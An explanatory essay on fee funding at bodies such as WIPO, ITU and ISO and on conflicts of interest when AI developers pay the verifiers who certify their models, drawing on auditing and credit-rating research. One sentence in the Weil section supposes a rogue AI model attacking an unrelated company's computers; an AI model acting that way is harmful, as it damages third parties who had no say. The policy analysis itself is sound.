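# Fee-funded international bodies and conflicts of interest in paid certification

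## How international bodies and certifiers are paid

International organisations get their income from three sources: dues owed by member states, gifts, and charges for services. Most of the large ones rely on dues and gifts. A few are fee-funded bodies, which get most of their income from charges on the users or firms they serve, register or license. For example, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that handles international patent and trademark applications, expects about 96% of its income for 2026–27 to come from fees, according to its *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance*. Outside the UN, private companies test products, inspect factories and audit management systems, and the firm that wants the certificate usually pays the company that issues it.

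Both arrangements contain a possible conflict of interest, since the body that judges an applicant also needs the applicant's money. Both also have an advantage, since a body with its own income does not have to ask governments for money. How much each point matters depends on when the fee is due, what work it pays for, and whether the applicant could have used another body.

### Dues, gifts and fees

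An assessed contribution is the yearly payment that a member state owes an international organisation under an agreed scale. The UN sets each state's share of its regular budget by a formula based on capacity to pay. Shares range from 0.001% to 22%, and only the United States pays the maximum (Tamonan, 2026, *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*). The International Maritime Organization bases contributions on the tonnage of each state's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization bases them on each state's share of trade. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, favours scales of this sort because the states that benefit most from the organisation then pay the most.

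These contributions are obligations, but the organisation has few means of collecting them. According to the United Nations (2025), member states owed $1.87 billion to its regular budget at the end of September 2025, including $1.495 billion owed by the United States. In December the General Assembly cut the regular budget for 2026 by 9%, to $3.45 billion. Even so, by late January the Secretary-General was warning of "imminent financial collapse" (Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation, 2026). The UN can suspend the voting rights of members that don't pay their dues, as it did with Lebanon in 2023 (Curl). This penalty may work on a small debtor but have little effect on a very large one.

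Voluntary contributions are gifts from states, foundations or other institutions, and the donor can stop them at any time. On Tamonan's figures, they made up 68.4% of the UN system's $68.3 billion income in 2024, while assessed contributions made up about a fifth. Donors earmarked $41.4 billion of the $46.8 billion they gave, meaning that they decided how it would be used. Some agencies have little other income. Curl puts the voluntary share of the International Organization for Migration's 2024 budget at 95%. He also repeats some observers' suspicion that the World Health Organization (WHO) was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency for fear of losing China's voluntary contributions. Even if that suspicion is wrong, member states might worry about the incentive. In 2022 they agreed to raise assessed contributions to half of WHO's core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. In 2020–21 these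 contributions had covered only 16% of the approved budget, according to WHO.

Fees are the smallest of the three sources. The UN Chief Executives Board (2024), which compiles the system's accounts, does not report fees separately but includes them in "revenue from other activities". That category came to $5.3 billion in 2024, or 7.8% of the total. One agency, the UN Office for Project Services, is funded entirely by payment for its services. Klabbers (2025), in *International Organizations as Sellers of Goods and Services*, finds that such sales have grown significantly over the past few decades. His examples include visa services for governments and route charges for aircraft. The UN's cash crisis has increased interest in this kind of funding. Franczak and Abrar (2026), in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, treat WIPO and the International Telecommunication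 Union (ITU) as models of agencies that raise revenue by selling a service.

ITU, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, has a mixed budget, with planned revenue of CHF 332.4 million for 2026 and 2027 together. About CHF 67.6 million of this, or a fifth, is cost recovery, chiefly from publications and charges for processing satellite filings, according to ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025). Nearly all the rest is assessed contributions, but at ITU these include dues from companies and other organisations that join as "Sector Members", which come to CHF 28.2 million over the two years. A low fee share therefore does not prove that a body takes little money from firms.

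The two main standards organisations depend more heavily on sales. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, which sell its standards and pay it royalties. These royalties made up CHF 14.9 million of its CHF 49.9 million revenue in 2024, or 30%, according to ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*. At the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical goods, net sales and royalties made up CHF 17.2 million of CHF 36.1 million in 2025 (IEC, 2026).

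### When the fee falls due

Two bodies funded entirely by fees can have very different incentives to approve an applicant, depending on which event triggers payment.

| Kind of fee | When the payer owes it | Does income rise when the body says yes? |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | On applying, whatever the outcome | Not directly |
| Approval fee | On a favourable decision | Yes, at once |
| Renewal fee | When the holder extends a right or certificate | Yes, later: each approval creates a possible future payer |
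| Royalty on sales | As the holder sells the approved product | Yes, and by more if the product sells well |
| Yearly charge on licence holders | Every year that the licence lasts | Yes, and withdrawing a licence cuts income |

A little algebra shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that *N* firms apply in a given year and the body approves a share *p* of them. Every applicant pays *a*. Each approved firm pays a further *g* on approval and then *r* a year for the *T* years that it keeps its licence. Income from that year's applicants is

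*Income = N × [a + p × (g + r × T)]*

A body earns *g + r × T* more by approving an application than by refusing it. If the application costs $1,000, the approval $2,000 and the licence $500 a year for ten years, the body earns $1,000 from a firm it rejects and $8,000 from a firm it approves. If the body charges only an application fee, *g* and *r* are zero, *p* drops out of the formula, and the body earns the same whether it approves or rejects the firm.

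*N* may depend on *p*. If applicants can choose their certifier, a reputation for refusals drives them away, so even a flat application fee rewards leniency. The formula also leaves out costs. A yearly charge that only covers the cost of a yearly inspection leaves no surplus, but the body's staff and budget still grow with the number of licence holders.

ITU's fees for satellite filings come close to a pure charge for work done. A filing is a government's notice, often on behalf of a commercial operator, of the frequencies and orbits that a planned satellite network will use. Fees are meant to cover the cost of processing these notices, but they have not done so since 2021, because filings have become more numerous and complex while fees have not kept pace. Each member state also gets one free filing a year, and a state with several can use it on the most expensive. Member states' assessed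 contributions have filled the gap, according to ITU's *Satellite network filings* (2026), which puts the full cost at CHF 15.8 million. ITU has budgeted for CHF 14.5 million a year in fees. Fees are not necessarily a steadier source of money than governments, since fee income varies with the number of filings, and the secretariat describes this variation as a threat to ITU's financial stability.

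Renewals are an important source of income for private certifiers. Sales at SQS, a Swiss company that audits other firms' management systems, fell by 3.3% in 2025 because 2024 had been a recertification year, according to its *Events, Developments, and Target Achievement*. A certifier that relies on renewals has a reason to keep the clients it has already approved, which is a different temptation from passing new ones too easily.

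ISO's royalties fit the table less neatly because they come from sales of standards, and ISO itself certifies nobody. It earns more when more people buy a standard, whether or not their products would pass a test against it. The corresponding worry is about access to standards. IEC lists among its risks that free standards would disrupt its business model.

### What the fee pays for

Fees may pay for three different jobs. Recording means entering a claim in a register, with a date and perhaps a place in a queue, without vouching for its merits. Examining means testing the claim against legal criteria, as a patent office does when it checks whether an invention is new. Certifying means telling outsiders, such as buyers, passengers or insurers, that a product, firm or activity meets a standard of safety or quality.

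Registers, patent offices and safety certifiers differ in who is harmed when they wrongly approve something. A register that accepts a bad claim does limited harm, because others can usually contest the claim later. A bad patent burdens the owner's competitors, who are often companies with lawyers and a motive to fight it. A bad safety certificate harms people outside the transaction who relied on it because they could not check the product themselves. The success of a fee-funded register is therefore weak evidence that a fee-funded safety certifier will work well.

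Some international bodies combine several roles. ITU staff examine the technical details of each satellite filing, but they do not guarantee that the satellite will work. IEC writes standards and also administers four systems for certifying that products, services and people meet standards. Its income from these systems rose from CHF 3.2 million in 2021 to CHF 5.2 million in 2025.

Fee-funded bodies also differ in how much competition they face. ITU is a public monopoly, so a satellite operator that dislikes its procedures has no rival agency to turn to. Under IEC's systems, more than 200 certification bodies do the certifying, and those with the same scope can compete for the same manufacturer. Competition may lower prices and speed up service, but it also lets applicants threaten to take their business to another certifier.

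The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which a higher body approves and supervises certifiers. The certifier SQS names the Swiss Accreditation Service as by far its most important accreditor, ahead of Italy's Accredia. A lax certifier risks losing its accreditation, but only if the accreditor checks its work closely enough to notice.

### Independent of whom?

Suppose a town requires every car to pass a yearly brake test, which any licensed garage can carry out. The driver pays the garage that tests the car. This is an issuer-pays arrangement, in which the party being judged pays the judge. The name comes from credit rating, where the issuer of a bond pays the agency that rates it. Drivers hear that one garage passes nearly everything and take their cars there. This is certification shopping, which means choosing the certifier that seems likely to be most lenient. A taxi company comes to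 account for 60% of that garage's tests. Payer concentration, the extent to which a body's income depends on a few payers, is now high, and the manager knows that the garage might lose the company's business if it fails a taxi. If the garage overlooks worn brakes on taxis year after year, the result is capture, a lasting tilt of a body's decisions towards the interests of the firms it oversees.

A single lenient test does not amount to capture. Capture can also occur without a fee, since a salaried town inspector who hopes for a job with the taxi company might gradually become lenient too.

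The example also shows why it helps little to ask whether a body is independent without saying of whom. A body is more independent of another party the less that party can punish it for a decision. If an agency replaces a million francs of state dues with the same amount in fees from one large firm, it becomes more independent of governments but less independent of the firm, because a government can now do less damage by withholding its dues and the firm can do more by taking its business away.

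Fees from thousands of small users may reduce governments' influence over a body without giving any one payer much influence, since losing any one of them would matter little. Curl mentions the US Federal Reserve, which funds itself with interest on assets it owns and so depends on neither appropriations nor fees from the banks it supervises.

Governments remain involved even when an international body earns income from fees. At ITU, the Council, a body of member states, approves the fees that satellite operators pay, and its members have been arguing over how to calculate them. According to ITU, a working group failed to reach a conclusion and in 2026 recommended passing the matter to the Plenipotentiary Conference, the union's highest body.

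Curl suggests that an international AI organisation that enforces standards might charge frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, for audits. He counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many applications), and estimates that fees of roughly $200,000 each would raise about $10 million a year. Frontier developers would be unusual payers because there are even fewer of them, so payer concentration would be high from the start, and because a safety certificate would matter most to people who are neither paying for it nor issuing it. It is unclear whether charging these developers would free the certifier from governments or make it dependent on the developers.

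Some argue that fees make an agency independent, because a body with its own income can withstand governments that delay or cut their contributions or attach conditions to them. Others argue that fees give the payers influence, because the body comes to avoid decisions that would reduce its income. A third view is that the source of the money matters less than who chooses the certifier, and that a developer's payment does little harm as long as the developer cannot choose or replace the body that judges it.

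## The case that fees make an agency independent

A state that dislikes an agency's decision can delay its dues or cancel its donations without persuading anyone else. A user who needs a licence or registration has less leverage, because refusing to pay means going without it. An agency funded by such fees can therefore decide against a powerful state and still pay its staff. Supporters apply this reasoning to public agencies that charge for their services. A related argument is that private certifiers can safely take money from the firms they judge if a government licenses the certifiers.

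### Public agencies

Curl offers five principles for funding an international AI organisation. The most important here is that the organisation should be able to perform its core functions without voluntary contributions. He reasons that, given the rivalry between the United States and China, any decision that seems to favour one will probably upset the other. If the organisation depended on voluntary contributions, the states it was most likely to offend could paralyse it by withholding theirs. He would accept such contributions for peripheral work, such as one-off reports, under rules that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas has proposed. These include a minimum number of donors for each project and a cap on the share any one donor can provide.

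Another of Curl's principles is that the organisation should charge for some services to help cover its costs, though he notes that self-generated revenue rarely covers them all. His other two principles concern assessed contributions. He wants scales based on benefit, penalties for members that refuse to pay, and some flexibility for those that can't. During Greece's debt crisis in 2011, for example, the European physics laboratory CERN temporarily suspended the country's membership dues. An organisation needs a financial cushion to offer such relief. Under Curl's plan, fees only supplement dues, so the independence they provide is partial.

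One objection is that states have other ways to punish an agency, because they write the rules that make its fees payable. ITU's member states do this for satellite filings, and Curl's estimate of what AI audits might earn assumes that member states would pass laws requiring leading developers to undergo them. A defender of fees can reply that repealing a law is slower and more visible than paying late, and that changing a common fee schedule takes the agreement of other members. This seems right for most states, but it is less convincing for the United States or China, where most leading developers are based, because either country could remove much of the fee income by changing its own law.

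The premise that users will pay regardless holds only while they need the service and cannot get it elsewhere. A satellite operator has no alternative to the ITU, but a developer needs an international safety certificate only if some law or important customer requires one. Curl himself asks why a country would defer to an international enforcer when it and a few allies can set standards and write export controls on their own. He considers political feasibility a larger barrier than money for a body of this kind.

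Supporters also argue that fees are fair, because those who create the work pay for it. The scales of dues that Curl favours are based on the same idea. If CERN based its dues on personnel, Italy, with 16.1% of the staff, would pay more than Germany, with 9.3%, even though Germany has the larger economy. By the same reasoning, developers should pay to have their models tested, rather than taxpayers in a country with no AI industry. Critics can answer that the test mainly protects the public, and that a fixed charge burdens small firms most. Curl accepts that regulating only the most capable models might entrench the companies that already build them. But he thinks these companies could afford the audit fees, since publicly traded companies in the United States spend an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. However, a tax on developers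 that governments passed on to the certifier would be just as fair as fees paid to it directly.

One argument for fees is that they grow with an agency's workload, while a legislature may leave its budget unchanged as the work increases. The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips. Both parties have often supported the controls, yet the bureau relies on outdated computer systems and in 2025 faced a possible budget cut. But fees can also fall behind costs, as ITU's satellite fees did. The same could happen to an AI certifier if the number of frontier models stayed small while each took longer to test. The certifier could charge by the hour instead, but it would then profit from slow work.

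### Licensed private certifiers

Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, would leave most of the judging to private organisations. She developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the developers that would have to pay these organisations. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want, as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a general principle. Private regulators would then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes. Every company in the field would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. Governments would continue to audit the regulators and could suspend or revoke their licences.

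Their main example for frontier AI concerns biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. To get a licence, the company would have to convince a group of experts that its approval of a model justifies high confidence that the model won't help terrorists produce toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and would probably replace this general test with more specific ones as they learned more.

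The claim that developers can safely pay their regulators depends on the regulators competing on cost and efficiency rather than leniency. Hadfield and Clark argue that customers won't compare regulators on strictness, because every regulator must meet the government's outcomes to keep its licence. Competition should then make tests cheaper but not easier. If this is right, certification shopping is harmless, just as drivers can safely choose the cheapest brake test if every garage tests brakes properly.

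Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to operate in many countries, with a licence from each. A government that revoked its licence would end the regulator's income from that market but not from others. It might therefore be harder for one state to cut off the funding of a private regulator than that of an agency that relies on the state's dues, unless most of the regulator's customers needed access to that state's market.

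Certification is voluntary in Ball's version. A developer that is certified and passes a yearly audit gains protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, but loses it if the developer behaves recklessly or deceitfully. A government commission licenses the private bodies, which write their own technical standards. Fathom, a US nonprofit that has turned the idea into model legislation, would have a state's attorney general issue the licences. Its proposal offers certified developers a legal defence rather than complete immunity.

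This difference affects how much power the verifier has over its customers. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, assumes a government strong enough to make every AI company work with at least one regulator. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that finds all the verifiers too strict can refuse certification and accept the ordinary risk of being sued. How much it is willing to pay for certification therefore depends on how much it fears lawsuits.

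Ball's and Fathom's outlines leave open who pays the verifiers. Ball suggests that philanthropists could fund them generously, which would avoid dependence on developers but bring back dependence on donors. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) expects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

### Does government lack the expertise?

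Supporters of private certifiers argue that a government may be able to judge a verifier but not a developer, because checking results takes less expertise than inventing tests. Hadfield and Clark think that regulating AI will require new technology, much of it using AI. They argue that even if governments could hire top engineers, public employment would not give those engineers the incentives or support to develop it. Ball adds that developers might hesitate to share commercially sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that legislatures move slowly by design, and that lawmakers without technical knowledge risk writing rules that are heavy-handed and ineffective.

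Some governments have shown more ability than this suggests. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard with numerical pass marks for generative AI. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. How these requirements will affect the quality and cost of the systems is unclear, but a state body produced them quickly. Britain created a public institute to evaluate AI models, with a budget that Curl put at £100 million in 2024, compared with $10 million for its US counterpart. A lack of expertise may therefore depend partly on how much a government chooses to spend.

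An essay in The Dispatch raises the further worry that private governance would make the problem worse, because officials would have less reason to follow technical work closely if outside bodies did it, and lawmakers might become complacent. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, stress instead that most expertise on frontier AI safety is now inside the companies that build the models, and they expect a market for verification to draw engineers and security researchers out of those companies. That would help governments if they could then hire some of these people, but the market would not provide the money to do so. Hadfield and Clark concede that their scheme needs well-funded public oversight and more technical experts in government.

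### Would the threat of revocation work?

Weil objects that a verifier that depends on developers for repeat business has an incentive to grade leniently. A government could try to prevent this by revoking licences, but it would need enough expertise to check the verifiers' technical judgements. He argues that a government with that expertise would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

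Hadfield and Clark reply that a government might have to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and that competing regulators would have a reason to expose one another's cheating. This is a good answer for industries with many firms, but there are so few frontier developers that supervising their verifiers might not reduce the number of organisations to watch. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were developing a type of AI.

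A simple calculation shows another reason why small numbers matter. Suppose that a verifier's future profits are worth *V*, and that one developer accounts for a share *s* of them. The developer will move to another verifier if it fails. If the verifier passes an unsafe model, there is a probability *d* that the government will find out and revoke its licence, which would cost it all its profits. Its expected profits are

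*If it fails the model: (1 − s) × V*

*If it passes the model: (1 − d) × V*

A verifier that cares only about profit will fail the model if *d* is greater than *s*. With 50 equal clients, the chance of detection must be above one in 50, and with three it must be above one in three. These figures assume that the developer could switch to a more lenient verifier. If all the others would fail the model too, the developer gains nothing by leaving, so even a verifier with three clients can fail it without losing the client.

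The chance of detection depends on the kind of harm. Car accidents are common enough for a government to compare the records of different regulators. Catastrophes caused by AI might be so rare that a careless verifier and a careful one would have the same record for years. The government would then have to judge their methods, as the expert group does in the biological weapons example, but it supposedly lacks the expertise to do so.

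Ball tries to give developers a reason to avoid lenient verifiers. If a verifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. He calls this a blunt instrument. It could also make a commission reluctant to revoke a licence, since doing so might expose several large companies to lawsuits at once. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), a bill to license verifiers, leaves less discretion because it generally requires revocation when a verified system causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent. Ball also suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the verifiers' boards. These rules address personal conflicts of interest but would not make a verifier less dependent on its largest client.

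Both sides cite the credit rating agencies, whose ratings failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark blame a lack of formal government oversight and the agencies' protection from liability for their errors, while Weil blames issuers' freedom to shop for a favourable rating. Closer supervision should make ratings more accurate if Hadfield and Clark are right, even while issuers continue to choose and pay the agencies, but it should make much less difference if Weil is right.

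Fathom prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical and other products for more than a century. Weil points out that its early backers were fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but he thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. AI customers may also care about certificates, and Ball expects developers to need good reputations to sell to companies in regulated industries. A bank might insist on a strict verifier if a faulty model could leak its clients' data, but it would have much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a toxin.

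## The case that fees give the payers influence

United States law requires listed companies to hire independent auditors. The companies choose and pay the auditors, so an auditor who refuses to approve a company's accounts may lose the client. Critics of fee funding think this gives the client influence over the verdict, and that a certifier funded by fees from AI developers would face the same pressure. Most of their evidence comes from auditing and credit rating, where private firms compete for clients, so it applies less directly to a public agency that has no rivals.

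### How payment leads to leniency

Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, according to research reviewed by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Some auditors also offer a cheap first audit in the hope of profitable work later, and there is some evidence that this makes them more likely to give in to the client. But there was only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers the quality of audits. Studies disagreed on whether large audit firms resist pressure better than small ones because no single client matters much to them. Moore and colleagues note that a partner's career can depend on one client even when the firm's survival does not. Spreading income across many clients may therefore protect a firm's judgement less than its accounts suggest.

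A certifier has more to lose by upsetting a client if it also sells that client other services. By 1999, services other than auditing brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits. Some studies found that high consulting fees biased auditors' judgement, while others disputed this. Many accountants argued that an auditor who also advises a client understands its accounts better. An AI evaluator that advised developers on making their models safer could likewise argue that this helped it understand the models, but it would also have more income to lose by upsetting the developers.

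Income may also rise with approvals. According to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), a bond issuer typically pays a credit rating agency only if the agency publishes the rating, and then pays a yearly fee for as long as the bonds are outstanding. An unfavourable verdict therefore brings in less money, even if the client makes no threat. The temptation to approve can also affect a monopoly, or an agency with thousands of small payers, none of whom could influence it alone.

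Staff at a certifying body may hope to work for the payer later. People moved between Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Moore and colleagues argue that such moves give auditor and client a common identity, and they thought the limits Congress imposed after the scandal were too weak.

Moore and colleagues think it is rare for auditors to knowingly trade their judgement for money. In their theory of "moral seduction", the pressures build gradually, and most professionals go on believing that their decisions are justified. They imagine an auditor who lets a client use an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client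 will correct it before the next audit, and by the fourth year the two are covering it up together.

This is a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, rather than a reconstruction of events. But a certifier that reviewed successive versions of an AI model might face a similar difficulty. If it refused to certify a new version because of a fault the old one shared, it would be admitting that the old certificate was a mistake.

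Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of the theory on 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. The researchers told half of them that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those told the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference is modest, but the auditors had no real client to lose. They also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Andersen and the consent form mentioned bias in its title. When the auditors made their own valuations, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

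In a second experiment, 56 volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. They then privately estimated its value for the researchers, and earned extra if they came close to an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. When the researchers asked the volunteers how far their roles had influenced them, the answers accounted for only about $1 million of the gap.

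The volunteers on a fixed fee were not significantly less biased than those whose pay depended on the sale price or on the client's goodwill. This is a problem for critics of fees, because if people lean towards whoever they work for, however they are paid, then an evaluator employed by a government may lean towards the government. However, the experiment had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a real effect of money. The volunteers had also begun as advocates, which a certifier is not supposed to be.

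Direct pressure also seems to matter. The Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada describes a study in which highly experienced auditors dealt with a client that was negotiating a merger. In one version, the client told the auditor to waive any further changes to the accounts and linked the auditor's future engagement to the success of the talks. The researchers found that pressure from clients and from the auditors' own firms reduced scrutiny of aggressive accounting.

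### When a certifier gains by approving

A small model shows how these pressures might combine for a certifier that cares only about money. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a published result. Suppose that a developer submits an AI model whose safety is doubtful. Let *V* be the future fees the certifier expects from this client, including any side business, and *q* the added chance of losing the client after a refusal. Let *L* be the certifier's loss if a wrong approval comes to light, and *p* the chance that this happens. The certifier gains by approving when

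*q × V > p × L*

If *V* is $10 million and *q* is 0.5, a refusal costs the certifier $5 million in expected fees. If *L* is $50 million and *p* is 0.05, an approval costs it $2.5 million in expected penalties, so it approves. But if the developer has nowhere else to go, *q* is close to zero and the certifier refuses, even though the developer would pay the same fees. With the other figures unchanged, the certifier refuses whenever *q* is below 0.25.

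The value of *p* is the product of two probabilities. If there is one chance in four that the model is unsafe, and one in five that an unsafe model will cause visible harm that investigators trace back to the certifier, then *p* is 0.05. A government could double *p* by investigating more thoroughly, which in this example would leave the certifier indifferent between approving and refusing. Doubling the penalty would have the same effect, but only if the certifier could pay it. A certifier worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, however much damage its mistake causes.

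The earlier comparison between a verifier's chance of detection and its largest client's share of its profits is a special case of this inequality, in which the client is certain to leave and a verifier that is detected loses its entire business.

The person who makes the decision may have different incentives from the firm. Suppose the partner in charge would lose $400,000 in future pay if the client left, and $1 million if the mistake came to light. With the original probabilities, refusing costs the partner an expected $200,000 and approving an expected $50,000. Even if the firm's penalty rose to $150 million, so that the firm did better by refusing, the partner would still do better by approving. Any loss from upsetting a client is also immediate, while exposure may come years later or never. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people who face a certain loss often prefer to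 gamble on a larger one.

A certifier may refuse a doubtful case because that is its job. The model describes only how strong the financial temptation to approve would be, and it covers only the fear of losing a client. If the certifier earns more from an approval than from a refusal, it has a reason to approve even when *q* is zero.

### Competition and shopping

Bolton and colleagues analyse a credit rating agency that weighs its fee against its reputation. In their model, an issuer wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, and only a bad one can default. The agency sets its fee, examines the investment and receives a signal that is usually right. It then shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer decides whether to buy and publish it. The issuer never buys a bad rating, because it would only put investors off, so the agency earns its fee only if it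 gives a good rating.

If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors learn whether the agency misreported its signal. If it did, they ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore inflates a rating when the fee exceeds the future profits it would lose if exposed, multiplied by the chance that a default will expose it.

Some investors in the model understand the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. When more investors take ratings at face value, a good rating is worth more to the issuer, and the agency can charge more for it. The model therefore predicts more rating inflation in a boom, when fewer investors do their own checks and defaults are less likely to reveal false ratings. It also predicts more inflation for large issuers and for those that return regularly, which is again the problem of payer concentration.

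Bolton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a market with two honest rating agencies is less efficient than a market with one, even though two opinions contain more information than one. If one agency rates an investment good and the other rates it bad, the issuer buys only the good rating and sells to trusting investors, who don't know about the bad one.

Competition could still help if it made agencies more honest, because two honest agencies are better than one dishonest one. A monopolist can charge more for an inflated rating than a competitor can, but it also has more future profit to lose. In a two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out, so competition does not make honesty more likely and the monopoly is always more efficient.

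The result holds only if enough investors are trusting. If every investor allowed for the missing ratings, issuers would gain nothing by hiding them. Large companies that buy AI services may be able to make such allowances, but most people who might rely on a safety certificate probably could not.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, show how published ratings can be too high even if no agency inflates them. In their model, agencies rate honestly but sometimes disagree, and an issuer collects several ratings and discloses only the most favourable. Shopping for ratings has little benefit for simple assets, because the agencies mostly agree, but ratings of complex assets differ enough to make it worthwhile.

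A producer that publishes only the best of several scores can overstate its product's quality even if each evaluator is right on average. Suppose a product's true quality is 70 on some scale. If the product is simple, each evaluator gives it either 69 or 71, with equal probability, and a producer that obtains two scores and publishes the better one will publish 70.5 on average. If the product is complex, and each evaluator gives it 60 or 80 with equal probability, the average published score rises to 75. With five evaluators, it is above 79.

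This theory could also explain why the trouble with ratings appeared so late. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and until shortly before the financial crisis, agencies raised ratings more often than they cut them. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that issuers could have shopped for ratings all along but had little reason to until assets became more complex. If so, a long and satisfactory record of paid certification for simple products is weak evidence that it would work for frontier AI models, which are much harder to evaluate.

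Competition is less harmful if the client does not control what the public sees. Wang and Xu (2015) find in *Race to the Top* that competition increases rating inflation when agencies publish only the ratings that issuers request. If agencies can also publish unsolicited ratings, competition reduces inflation and investors are better off. Outsiders can test an AI model that is already on sale, but they would need the developer's cooperation to examine one before its release.

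Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay for a rating before they see it, whatever the result. This removes the agency's reason to inflate the rating, but the issuer could still hide a bad one. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require agencies to disclose every rating that an issuer has paid for. An agency that has already been paid may not work very hard, so they also want a regulator to oversee its methods. The issuer still pays under all these rules, which suggests that the conditions of payment may matter more than who pays.

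### AI developers as clients

Weil expects developers to shop for the most lenient of the licensed verifiers (independent verification organizations, or IVOs). Hadfield and Clark answer that every verifier must meet outcomes set by the government, but this safeguard depends on how precisely the government can check those outcomes. If reasonable experts could disagree about whether a model passes, its developer could choose a lenient verifier that still complies with its licence.

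Shopping for a certifier does more damage, in Weil's view, if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits. His example is SB 813, a California bill that Fathom backed. A developer that might have to pay for any harm its models cause has a reason to reduce the risk in whatever way is most cost-effective. Once it is protected, it only has a reason to do what the protection requires. It also has more to lose if a certifier refuses it, so it is more likely to take its business elsewhere, and *q* rises.

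The strength of this objection depends on how much protection the certificate gives. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which, according to Weil, certification would help a company in court without shielding it completely. Supporters could also reply that, in a voluntary scheme, some developers would avoid verification if it brought them no legal benefit.

Weil's other argument is that much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never agreed to it. A rogue model might attack the computers of a company that had nothing to do with it, without harming its developer or its users. That company would have had no say in the choice of verifier, and it would not be a customer who could stop buying. By contrast, investors who lose money on a false rating can ignore the agency next time, which gives the agency in Bolton and colleagues' model a reason to be honest. If a verifier's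 mistakes mainly hurt strangers, its clients' customers may not care enough to make those clients drop the verifier, although a disaster might still have political consequences for it. Weil would therefore rather give the job to insurers, which would have to pay for the harm.

### Reputation and revocation

Defenders of paid certification reply that a lenient certifier would soon lose its business because nobody would trust its certificates. This argument has some merit, since a developer that wants to convince a cautious customer may prefer a strict verifier, and a few well-known refusals could then attract business. Weil accepts that the fear of losing its reputation or licence would give a verifier some reason to be rigorous, but he expects the pressure from developers to be stronger.

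Arthur Andersen's history partly supports him. Its clients included Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and WorldCom, which later cut its reported profits by $9 billion. Andersen had a valuable name to protect and an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards. Its leaders overruled that group's recommendations on Enron, according to Moore and colleagues. The firm shut down after a criminal case over obstruction of justice, and the risk of such a severe penalty had not deterred it. But one failure cannot show how often fear of punishment led other auditors to refuse, and the scandals that auditors prevent rarely make the news.

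The threat of revocation depends on whether a regulator can tell a lenient decision from an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can do this after a default, and call the assumption "somewhat extreme". At hearings on auditors' independence in 2000, members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate bias. The industry's lobbyists replied that there was no evidence of a single audit tainted by consulting work. Moore and colleagues argue that if bias is mostly unconscious, such a memo may never exist. A regulator could instead judge by results, as Minnesota's bill would generally require. It would then not need to prove intent, but it would act too late to prevent the harm and might punish a careful verifier for bad luck.

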